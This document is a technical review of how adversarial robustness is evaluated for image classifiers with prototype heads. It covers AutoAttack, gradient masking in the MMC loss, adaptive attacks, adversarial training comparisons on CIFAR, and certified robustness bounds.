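*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that evaluators can't weaken them through bad tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

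- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. It starts with a step of twice the budget, and halves the step and returns to the best image so far whenever progress stalls.
- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a different loss, described below, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a given wrong class, also for nine classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches, up to 5,000 times, and keeps the ones that help.

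Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components from recent papers on defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper gave. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. AutoAttack is still the common way to measure robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust classifiers.

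Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that includes adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

### What the prototype papers reported

Four groups reported substantial robustness on CIFAR-10 without training on adversarial images. Pang and colleagues used their MMC loss, which pulls features toward fixed centres.

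Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, kept cross-entropy and added a "prototype conformity loss" at three depths of the network. The loss pulls features towards a learned prototype of their class and pushes them away from the other prototypes. Their network predicts with a softmax, though they found that choosing the class of the nearest prototype worked equally well.

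Fostiropoulos and Itti used their own prototype head. In *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2021) used gradient descent to spread their prototypes apart in 100 dimensions, then fixed them before training.

The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of about 8/255.

| Method | Backbone | Clean accuracy | Attack steps | Robust accuracy | Softmax network, same attack |
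|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC loss | ResNet-32 | 92.7 | 50 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| MMC loss | ResNet-110 | 93.6 | 50 | 31.4 | 2.9 |
| Prototype conformity loss | ResNet-110 | 90.5 | 10 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fostiropoulos and Itti's head | ResNet-18 | 89.0 | 7 | 31.6 | 0.1 |
| Repulsive prototypes | ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 20 | 51.3 | 0 |

Croce and Hein list the conformity-loss figure as 32.3%. Mustafa and colleagues report 32.6% in their own tables, or 27.2% when the attack starts from a random point within the budget. For comparison, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the best-known early network trained on adversarial images from 87.1% on clean images to 44.0%.

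### Why the usual attack stalled on the MMC network

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including the MMC loss, and got past all of them. For the MMC loss, they first looked at the network's logits, which are its negative distances to the centres, and found that the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200.

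Those numbers follow from the design. Pang and colleagues place ten centres at distance 10 from the origin in a simplex arrangement, so the squared distance between any two is 222. Training pulls each image's features almost onto the centre for its class, so their squared distance is near 0 to that centre and near 222 to the others.

The cross-entropy attack can't work with such logits. Every term in the gradient of cross-entropy has the probability of a wrong class as a factor, and here that probability is about $e^{-200}$, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change, however many steps the attack takes. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial images exist nearby but the gradient does not point to them.

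The scale of the logits doesn't affect which class the network predicts, so an attacker can divide them all by a large constant and recover a usable gradient. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a different CIFAR-10 network, where PGD had almost no effect until they divided the logits. When Tramèr and colleagues did the same to the MMC network, its accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%.

Croce and Hein's replacement loss removes the scale altogether. For an image of class y, with the logits sorted so that $z_{(1)}$ is the largest, it is

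$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −0.5 for logits of −1, −5 and −9, where the first belongs to the correct class. Multiplying the logits by 50, to −50, −250 and −450, leaves the loss at −0.5, although the cross-entropy gradient has vanished at that scale. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss.

Anyone running AutoAttack on a prototype head should give it the negative squared distances, one per class, instead of the probabilities, because this loss is also flat when the probabilities have already rounded to 1 and 0.

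### The adapted attacks that were still too weak

Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks by replacing cross-entropy with their own training loss, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the MMC paper has no analysis of adaptive attacks. With this loss, the untargeted attack pushes the features away from the correct centre, and the targeted attack pulls them towards a wrong one. The 24.8% and 31.4% come from the untargeted attack, so vanishing probabilities can't explain those figures.

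The untargeted version has a different fault. Moving the features away from the correct centre need not bring them closer to a wrong one. In the three-class example, with centres A = (2, 0), B = (−1, √3) and C = (−1, −√3), moving an image's features from (2.5, 0) to (10, 0) raises the MMC loss from 0.125 to 32, but the image is still in class A and is farther from the boundary than before. Moving the features along a third coordinate, where every centre is zero, also raises the loss without changing the class. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when an input that maximizes it may still be classified correctly.

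Pang and colleagues recommend in their appendix a better objective for changing the predicted class, the loss for the nearest wrong centre minus the loss for the correct one. They used it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed an average change of Euclidean length 0.17, with brightness values scaled from 0 to 1, to fool the MMC network. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is less than one brightness level each. The attack may concentrate the change on a few pixels, so this alone doesn't prove that the network fails at 8/255. The softmax network needed 0.07 and a softmax network trained on adversarial images needed more than 0.6, so by this measure the MMC network was much closer to the undefended network than to the robust one.

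Pang and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack, which estimates the gradient by making random changes to the image and observing the loss. Accuracy was 57% with 128 random changes per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real, since the figures were approaching those of the white-box attack. But accuracy was still falling at the largest setting, and the attack had the same fault as their PGD attack because it used the same objective.

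The attack that succeeded is simple. For each class i, Tramèr and colleagues minimized

$$\lVert h - m_i \rVert^2$$

over the permitted changes to the image, where $m_i$ is the centre of class i. Accuracy fell below 0.5%. Up to a constant factor, this is the targeted objective that Pang and colleagues had already used, and their targeted runs had left 26.6%. The main difference seems to be that Tramèr and colleagues tried every class for each image, and one success was enough.

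This also weakens the MMC paper's evidence on where to place the centres. Randomly placed centres scored 18.4% under the 50-step attack, and the simplex arrangement scored 24.8%. If the true figure for the simplex arrangement is close to zero, we can learn little from the difference about how centre placement affects robustness.

### What AutoAttack left

Croce and Hein tested the ResNet-110 version of the MMC network and the conformity-loss network. The table shows accuracy in percent.

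| | MMC loss | Prototype conformity loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52 | 89.16 |
| As originally reported | 31.4 | 32.32 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48 | 8.16 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted scale-free loss | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| FAB | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 33.91 |
| All four combined | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The cross-entropy attack fooled the MMC network on only about 4% of images, while the two attacks below it in the table succeeded on every image. The cross-entropy attack did not fail this badly on any other network in the study. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, left more than a third of the images correctly classified on both networks, so withstanding a gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness.

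Cross-entropy worked reasonably well against the conformity-loss network and cut its accuracy to 8.2%, so most of the original 32% came from attacks that were too short. Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction, and a single reversal leaves it at 80%. A pixel that starts at a random point on one side of its original value can't reach the edge on the other side.

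Mustafa and colleagues had also checked for gradient masking. Multi-step attacks lowered accuracy more than the one-step attack, white-box attacks lowered it more than attacks generated on another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew. Attacking the combined training loss as well changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. These results are what a robust network should produce, but the network's robust accuracy was still only 0.28%. The checks can reveal masking but can't show that an attack ran long enough.

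### Why separating the classes did not help

Mustafa and colleagues support their method with a geometric argument. If the budget lets an attacker move an image's features by at most λ, and the closest features of different classes are more than 2λ apart, no attack can succeed. The argument is sound, but their loss controls only the gap between classes and doesn't limit λ, which depends on how strongly the backbone amplifies small changes to the image. A network can double the gap by doubling all its features, but this also doubles λ.

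Khan and colleagues make the same objection to prototype heads in general, and their MNIST experiments support it. They put a linear head, a support vector machine and an LVQ-type prototype head on an ordinary backbone, and accuracy essentially collapsed for all three under PGD with a budget of 0.20. The prototype head on a backbone trained to limit λ did best, with about 53% accuracy. They didn't run AutoAttack, so that figure may be too high.

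### The remaining 11%

When Fostiropoulos and Itti ran AutoAttack, their model kept a robust accuracy of 11.09% and all their baselines fell to zero. They don't name the dataset for this test, though their main comparison suggests CIFAR-10. If so, AutoAttack broke about two thirds of the images that survived the seven-step attack in their main table, where the model's robust accuracy was 31.6%. The AutoAttack result would also be only about one percentage point above the 10% that a classifier would score on CIFAR-10, under any attack, by giving every image the same label.

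The main table has further signs of weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31.6% under PGD without a random start and 44.9% under PGD with one. On MNIST, with 20 steps and a budget of 0.3, the same model scored 27.7% under PGD and 90.0% under the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same procedure. Even the undefended MNIST network scored 77.0% under the basic iterative method, against 1.7% under PGD. These gaps suggest a problem with the attack settings, probably the step size.

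The 11% is harder to reconcile with the ablation runs, whose base model scored only 5.2% under the seven-step attack. Fostiropoulos and Itti list fourteen settings for CIFAR-10, with a highest seven-step result of 6.8%. AutoAttack is much stronger than seven steps of PGD, so any of these networks would almost certainly score below 6.8% under it. The 11% must therefore come from a different network or a different checkpoint of the same one.

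Fostiropoulos and Itti reported their most robust checkpoint, which could account for part of the gap. Serban and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of their prototype networks rose and then fell during training while clean accuracy stayed steady, so the choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. Selecting checkpoints by their accuracy under a weak attack also favours those on which that attack works worst, including any with masked gradients. If Fostiropoulos and Itti selected on the test images, the reported figure is also biased upwards.

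Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. One defence unrelated to prototypes had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a longer run of Square Attack alone reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The natural next test for Fostiropoulos and Itti's network would be to run the attack that broke the MMC loss on the same checkpoint that produced the 11%, targeting each wrong prototype in turn. If accuracy stayed near 11%, that would be a real but small gain over a softmax network. The result would also need repeating over several training runs, given the gap between the main table and the ablation.

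### Detecting attacked images instead

A classifier that can't resist adversarial images might still detect them. Fostiropoulos and Itti tested this by treating PGD images as out-of-distribution inputs and using the highest class probability as the detection score. Their model reached an AUROC of 66.5% on CIFAR-10 and 66.0% on SVHN, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images also accepts 89.9% of the attacked ones, so the score is close to useless as a filter.

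They conclude that their baselines have no power to detect attacks, because the detection error was 50%, the same as guessing, in all but one of the baseline tests. But that figure assumes that the detector rejects the least confident images. Most of the baselines had an AUROC far below 50%, which means that the score does separate attacked images from clean ones, but in the opposite direction. For example, a softmax network with an added contrastive loss had an AUROC of 12.0% on SVHN, which becomes 88.0% if the detector rejects the most confident images instead. This probably happens because PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which makes the network very confident in the wrong class. An attacker who knew about such a detector could avoid it by stopping earlier.

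None of these tests used an attack designed to avoid detection. Tramèr and colleagues describe one that can be used against any head on top of a backbone. The attacker takes an ordinary image of another class and alters the target image until its features match. Everything computed from those features, including every distance to a prototype, then looks normal for the wrong class. This attack succeeded every time against a different defence, which classified images from the features of a fixed network.

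The same attack bears on a more recent claim in *KoALA*, which extends its detector by adding a short code, such as 001 or 010, to each class prototype. It then trains a small extra head to produce the right code for each image while the backbone stays frozen. The argument is that an attacker must now use part of the perturbation budget to change the code. But if the extra head works from the backbone's features, an image whose features match those of another class will get that class's code without any further perturbation.

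### Signs of an overstated result

Measuring accuracy at a very large budget is a quick way to check whether an attack is strong enough. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. It was a relative of the prototype head, in which several networks predict the bits of a code and the classifier picks the class with the nearest code. They removed some numerically unstable steps from its output, switched to a loss on the difference between logits, and targeted each wrong class five times from different starting points. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

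A slow decline in accuracy at moderate budgets is also suspicious. When Pang and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the MMC network's accuracy fell only from 24.8% to 17.5%, while a softmax network trained on adversarial images fell from 53.9% to 21.5%. At the larger budget, the MMC network's accuracy was 13.4% under their targeted attack and 17.5% under the untargeted one. An untargeted attack has more ways to succeed, so it should do at least as well as a targeted one. If it does worse, its loss is poor.

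The repulsive prototypes of Serban and colleagues show several warning signs. They keep more than 60% of their robust accuracy when the budget doubles, which Serban and colleagues count as a strength. Accuracy drops from 51.3% with 20 attack steps to 48.4% with 100, so the shorter attack had not converged. After 100 epochs, robust accuracy was 48.7% with 100-dimensional prototypes and 38.7% with 200-dimensional ones, while clean accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points. This ten-point gap suggests that the attack's success depends on details of the loss surface.

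Their main argument that the robustness does not come from gradient masking is that adversarial images made on an ordinary softmax network did less harm than the white-box attack, leaving accuracy at 72.5%. Mustafa and colleagues' network passed the same check.

The combination of scores is itself a reason for doubt. It would make a ResNet-18 trained only on ordinary images more robust than the early network trained on adversarial images, and almost five points more accurate on clean ones, at 92.0%. In Croce and Hein's comparison, all the most robust CIFAR-10 networks used some form of adversarial training. Serban and colleagues' white-box tests use only PGD, with different budgets and numbers of steps. An attack that minimizes the distance to each wrong prototype in turn, for at least 100 steps and from several starting points, would settle whether the robustness is real.

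## Adding adversarial training or a robustness certificate

Without training on attacked images, Fostiropoulos and Itti's prototype network kept about 11% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the MMC and conformity-loss networks kept almost none. Two methods remain effective against strong attacks. Adversarial training uses attacked images as training data, and a robustness certificate proves that the predicted class is the same for every image within a stated distance of the input. Both work with a softmax head, so a prototype head is useful here only if it improves on what they achieve with softmax.

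### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds one step to the training loop. Before each weight update, the program attacks the current batch, and then it trains on the altered images:

$$\min_{\text{weights}} \;\; \operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)} \;\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y) .$$

Here $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The attack is usually PGD with ten steps of size 2/255. Training must repeat the attack for every batch because the network keeps changing. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

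Any prototype loss can serve as $\mathcal{L}$, but the designer also has to choose the loss that the attack tries to increase. The distance to the correct prototype minus the distance to the nearest wrong one is a safer choice than the distance to the correct prototype alone. Using only the distance to the correct prototype weakened the attacks on the MMC network. Many of the images a weak attack produces aren't adversarial, so the network gains little from training on them.

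### Fixed centres with adversarial training

Pang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-32 on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a softmax loss and with the MMC loss, using either targeted or untargeted attacks to make the images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under their own 50-step untargeted attack.

| Training attack | Loss | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
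|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Softmax | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| Untargeted | Softmax | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

Under targeted attacks, doubling the perturbation budget lowers the softmax network's accuracy by 32 points but the MMC network's by only 8. The smaller decline is suspicious and makes MMC's large lead under these attacks doubtful. Under untargeted attacks, MMC leads by 1.1 points at a budget of 8/255.

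RobustBench lists the adversarially trained MMC network at 43.5% under AutoAttack, 11.5 points below the 55.0% in the paper. Part of the old masking problem survives adversarial training. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone leaves the network at 57.1%, and its targeted attack with the scale-free loss brings it down to 43.5%. For standard adversarially trained softmax networks, those two attacks usually differ by less than four points. (The listed network has a clean accuracy of 80.9%, and the paper gives 81.8%, so it may come from a different training run.)

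RobustBench has no entry for the matching softmax network, but softmax networks of that period typically lost three to five points when AutoAttack replaced the original attack. A similar loss would put this one at about 49 to 51%, above the MMC network. MMC's small advantage under the paper's own attack is therefore weak evidence for the prototype loss, and the softmax network may well be more robust.

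The best-known early softmax network trained on attacked images matches the MMC network's robust accuracy, at 44.0%, and its clean accuracy is six points higher. But it is a WideResNet-34-10, which has many more channels per layer than a ResNet-32 and, in its standard form, roughly a hundred times as many weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the head.

### Learned prototypes with adversarial training

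Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with a method they call Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP). It keeps the earlier design, in which one set of vectors of fixed length serves as both classifier weights and prototypes. For each image x and its attacked copy x̃, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPP}}(x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPP}}(\tilde x) + \lambda \sum_k p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\tilde x)} \Big] ,$$

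plus the term that pushes neighbouring prototypes apart. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPP}}$ is the softmax loss with a pull towards the correct prototype. The sum over classes is zero when the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they drift apart. It comes from TRADES, an adversarial training method for softmax networks.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues intend the prototypes to learn only from clean images, to keep attacked images from pulling them out of place, while the backbone learns from both. But their algorithm also lets the probability-matching term move the prototypes, and that term depends on the attacked copies.

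All the networks in the table below are ResNet-18s trained for 110 epochs. The cosine head scales features and weights to length one and adds an angular margin, so it is close to a prototype head. Accuracies are in percent, and AutoAttack uses a budget of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.39 | 0.00 | 76.24 | 0.00 |
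| Adversarial training, softmax | 83.78 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 24.98 |
| TRADES, softmax | 81.38 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 25.06 |
| Adversarial training, cosine head | 80.28 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 25.73 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 25.39 |

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 48.2%, and Adv-DPNP adds one more percentage point. Adv-DPNP beats TRADES by only 18 images out of 10,000, and on CIFAR-100 the cosine head does slightly better than Adv-DPNP. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

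The gains in clean accuracy are a little larger, at 0.85 and 1.78 points over the best baseline, but they may not come from the prototypes. Adv-DPNP trains on both clean and attacked images, whereas standard adversarial training uses only attacked ones. The comparison doesn't include a softmax network trained on the same mixture, which would show how much the prototypes contribute.

Adv-DPNP's robustness appears genuine. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 53.3% with 20 steps to 52.5% with 500, and attacking the full training loss changed it by 0.3 points. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 4.5 points lower than under 20-step PGD, which is almost the same drop as the softmax network's and much smaller than the MMC network's.

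These runs also test whether separating the prototypes helps when the network is trained on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between two class vectors is 64.9° in the softmax network and 94.5° in Adv-DPNP, close to the maximum possible, 96.4°. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 53.0° to 89.5°. With this extra separation, robust accuracy improved by at most one point.

### Network size and training data

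Much larger gains have come from bigger networks and more training images. The table compares Adv-DPNP with CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench, which use ordinary heads. The synthetic images come from generative models. Robust accuracy is the lowest percentage that any evaluation has found for each entry.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Adv-DPNP | none | 84.6 | 49.2 |
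| ResNet-18, best entry without extra data | none | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million synthetic | 84.6 | 55.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7 | 73.7 |

A softmax ResNet-18 trained with a better recipe and no extra data is 3.3 points more robust than Adv-DPNP and has higher clean accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images is 13.6 points more robust than one trained with none, but not all of that gain is due to the data. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) warns that RobustBench entries also differ in architecture and training budget, so the effect of any one ingredient is hard to isolate.

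The CIFAR-100 results follow the same pattern. On RobustBench, the best ResNet-18 trained without extra data has 65.5% clean and 27.7% robust accuracy, compared with 59.8% and 25.4% for Adv-DPNP. The top entry, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.2% and 42.7%.

In a rough comparison at a larger size, a WideResNet-34-20 with a cosine head has a robust accuracy of 53.7% on CIFAR-10, and two softmax networks of the same architecture have 53.4% and 54.4%.

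More training data should keep improving robust accuracy for a while. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a scaling study on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rises with model and dataset size and levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining gap comes from altered images that also fool people.

AutoAttack can still overstate the robustness of the newest models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, lists a model with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack as the most robust on CIFAR-10. That model is the WideResNet-94-16 from the table with an extra operation inserted after training. RobustBench now lists it at 73.1%, because an attack adapted to that operation fooled the model more often. The unmodified network is therefore still ahead, at 73.7%.

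Adversarial training greatly reduces clean accuracy with either head. Among models that Bunzel could match with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture, it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Adv-DPNP loses 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.5 on CIFAR-100 relative to its own ordinarily trained ResNet-18, slightly less than the softmax version's losses of 10.6 and 18.3.

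### Deriving a certificate

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better attack may always turn up. A certificate does, and for a prototype head it needs only a limit on how far the backbone can move the features. Suppose that for any two images x and x′,

$$\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the backbone. If L = 2, changing an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 moves its features by at most 0.2.

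Let $d_y$ and $d_r$ be the ordinary, unsquared distances from h to the prototype of the true class, $m_y$, and to a rival prototype, $m_r$. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$d_r^2 - d_y^2 = 2\,h \cdot (m_y - m_r) + \lVert m_r \rVert^2 - \lVert m_y \rVert^2 .$$

If an attack moves h by a vector v, the right-hand side changes by $2\,v \cdot (m_y - m_r)$. In the worst case v points straight from the true prototype towards the rival, and the difference shrinks by $2 \lVert v \rVert \lVert m_r - m_y \rVert$. The true prototype stays closer as long as that is less than $d_r^2 - d_y^2$. Since $\lVert v \rVert$ is at most L times the change in the image, the class can't change while

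$$\lVert x' - x \rVert < \frac{d_r^2 - d_y^2}{2L \, \lVert m_r - m_y \rVert} .$$

The designer computes this radius for every wrong prototype and keeps the smallest.

With the three prototypes used earlier, an image of class A at h = (1, 0) has $d_y^2 = 1$, and $d_r^2 = 7$ for the rival prototype at (−1, √3). These two prototypes are √12 ≈ 3.46 apart, so with L = 1 the radius is (7 − 1)/(2 × 3.46) ≈ 0.87. The third prototype gives the same value by symmetry. With L = 10 the radius would be 0.087.

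A softmax head has the same certificate. Its radius is the difference between two logits divided by L times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For the equivalent linear layer in the example, the logits are 0 and −6 and the weight vectors differ by 6.93, which again gives 0.87. The radius also doesn't depend on the raw distance to the prototypes. An image at (1, 0, 5), far from every prototype along an unused direction, has the same radius of 0.87.

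With one prototype per class, the head can therefore improve the certificate only if training with it leaves the features farther from the class boundaries. In the example with L = 1, an image whose features lie exactly on its prototype has a certified radius of 1.73. Spreading the prototypes out has limited value, because a backbone with L = 1 can't put the features of two images farther apart than the images themselves are.

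The usual attack budget, a change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, is large by this measure. Its Euclidean length is 1.74 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. In the example, even an image exactly on its prototype would fall just short of being certified for that budget.

### Published bounds for prototype heads

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues derive bounds for radial-basis heads, where each class score $s_k$ is a weighted sum of similarities $e^{-d^2/\sigma}$. When the weights of each class are non-negative and sum to one, no change to h shorter than

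$$-\frac{\beta}{3} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{9} + \delta} , \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma}{6} \min_{k \ne y} \ln \frac{s_y}{s_k} ,$$

can alter the class. Here β is the largest distance from h to any prototype. With one prototype per class and σ = 1, the image at (1, 0) has δ = 1 and β = 2.65, so the bound is 0.45. The exact distance to the boundary is 0.87. The bound is loose because its proof applies the triangle inequality several times, but it covers heads whose class boundaries aren't flat. They also use δ as a training loss, so the network can learn to increase its own certified radius.

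The tests use MNIST without a backbone, so the model compares the prototypes with raw pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent for a change of Euclidean length 1.0. Certified accuracy is the share of test images the model classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least 1.0.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized LVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| Radial-basis head | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
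| Radial-basis head, trained with δ | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |

Training with δ raises certified accuracy from almost nothing to 15.2% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Generalized LVQ has a simpler bound, $(d_r - d_y)/2$, and twice that certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, which are far apart.

These bounds apply to changes in h, so with a deep backbone they give no guarantee for changes to the image without a value for L. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their deep models. They found that exponential similarities on top of a deep backbone were too unstable to train reliably.

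Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, supply the missing step. They prove that if a head tolerates any feature change up to ε, the whole classifier tolerates any image change up to ε/L. They then add a penalty to the Generalized LVQ loss that compares each training image x with a copy x′ carrying random noise:

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2 - L \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 \big), \qquad L = 1 .$$

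The penalty encourages the backbone to satisfy the Lipschitz limit but doesn't guarantee it, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. The CIFAR-10 backbone has 3,072 inputs and 64 features. Near a given image, it could stretch perturbations in 64 directions by a factor of about 7 and remove those in all the others, and the average noise vector would still satisfy the limit. A certified radius calculated with L = 1 would be about seven times too large.

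Khalid and Paaßen report no certified accuracy and tested robustness only against the one-step attack. They compared a linear head and an LVQ head, each with and without the penalty. Clean accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10. The LVQ head with the penalty was the most robust on all three of their datasets, followed by the LVQ head without it.

That ranking is the best evidence that the head matters once the backbone is constrained. A plausible reason for the ranking is that the penalty limits the features but leaves the weights of the linear head free to grow, so cross-entropy can become small while the features are still close to a boundary. The LVQ loss falls only when the features move towards their own prototype relative to the rival. But a one-step attack is too weak to settle whether the head matters, and Khalid and Paaßen call the robustness on the colour photographs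 unsatisfactory.

The nearest certified softmax result on CIFAR-10 is a five-layer network on RobustBench, with a provable accuracy of 32.2% at a budget of 8/255. Its proof bounds the outputs of each layer instead of using a single constant L. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy is between 32.2% and 32.6%. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of 44.7%, about half that of the adversarially trained networks.

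No certified accuracy figure exists for a deep prototype network. A fair test would use a backbone whose layers are built so that they can't increase the distance between two inputs, train it once with a softmax loss and once with a prototype loss, and compare certified accuracy at the same radius. Because the two heads share the same formula, any difference would come from how far each loss moves the features from the decision boundaries.
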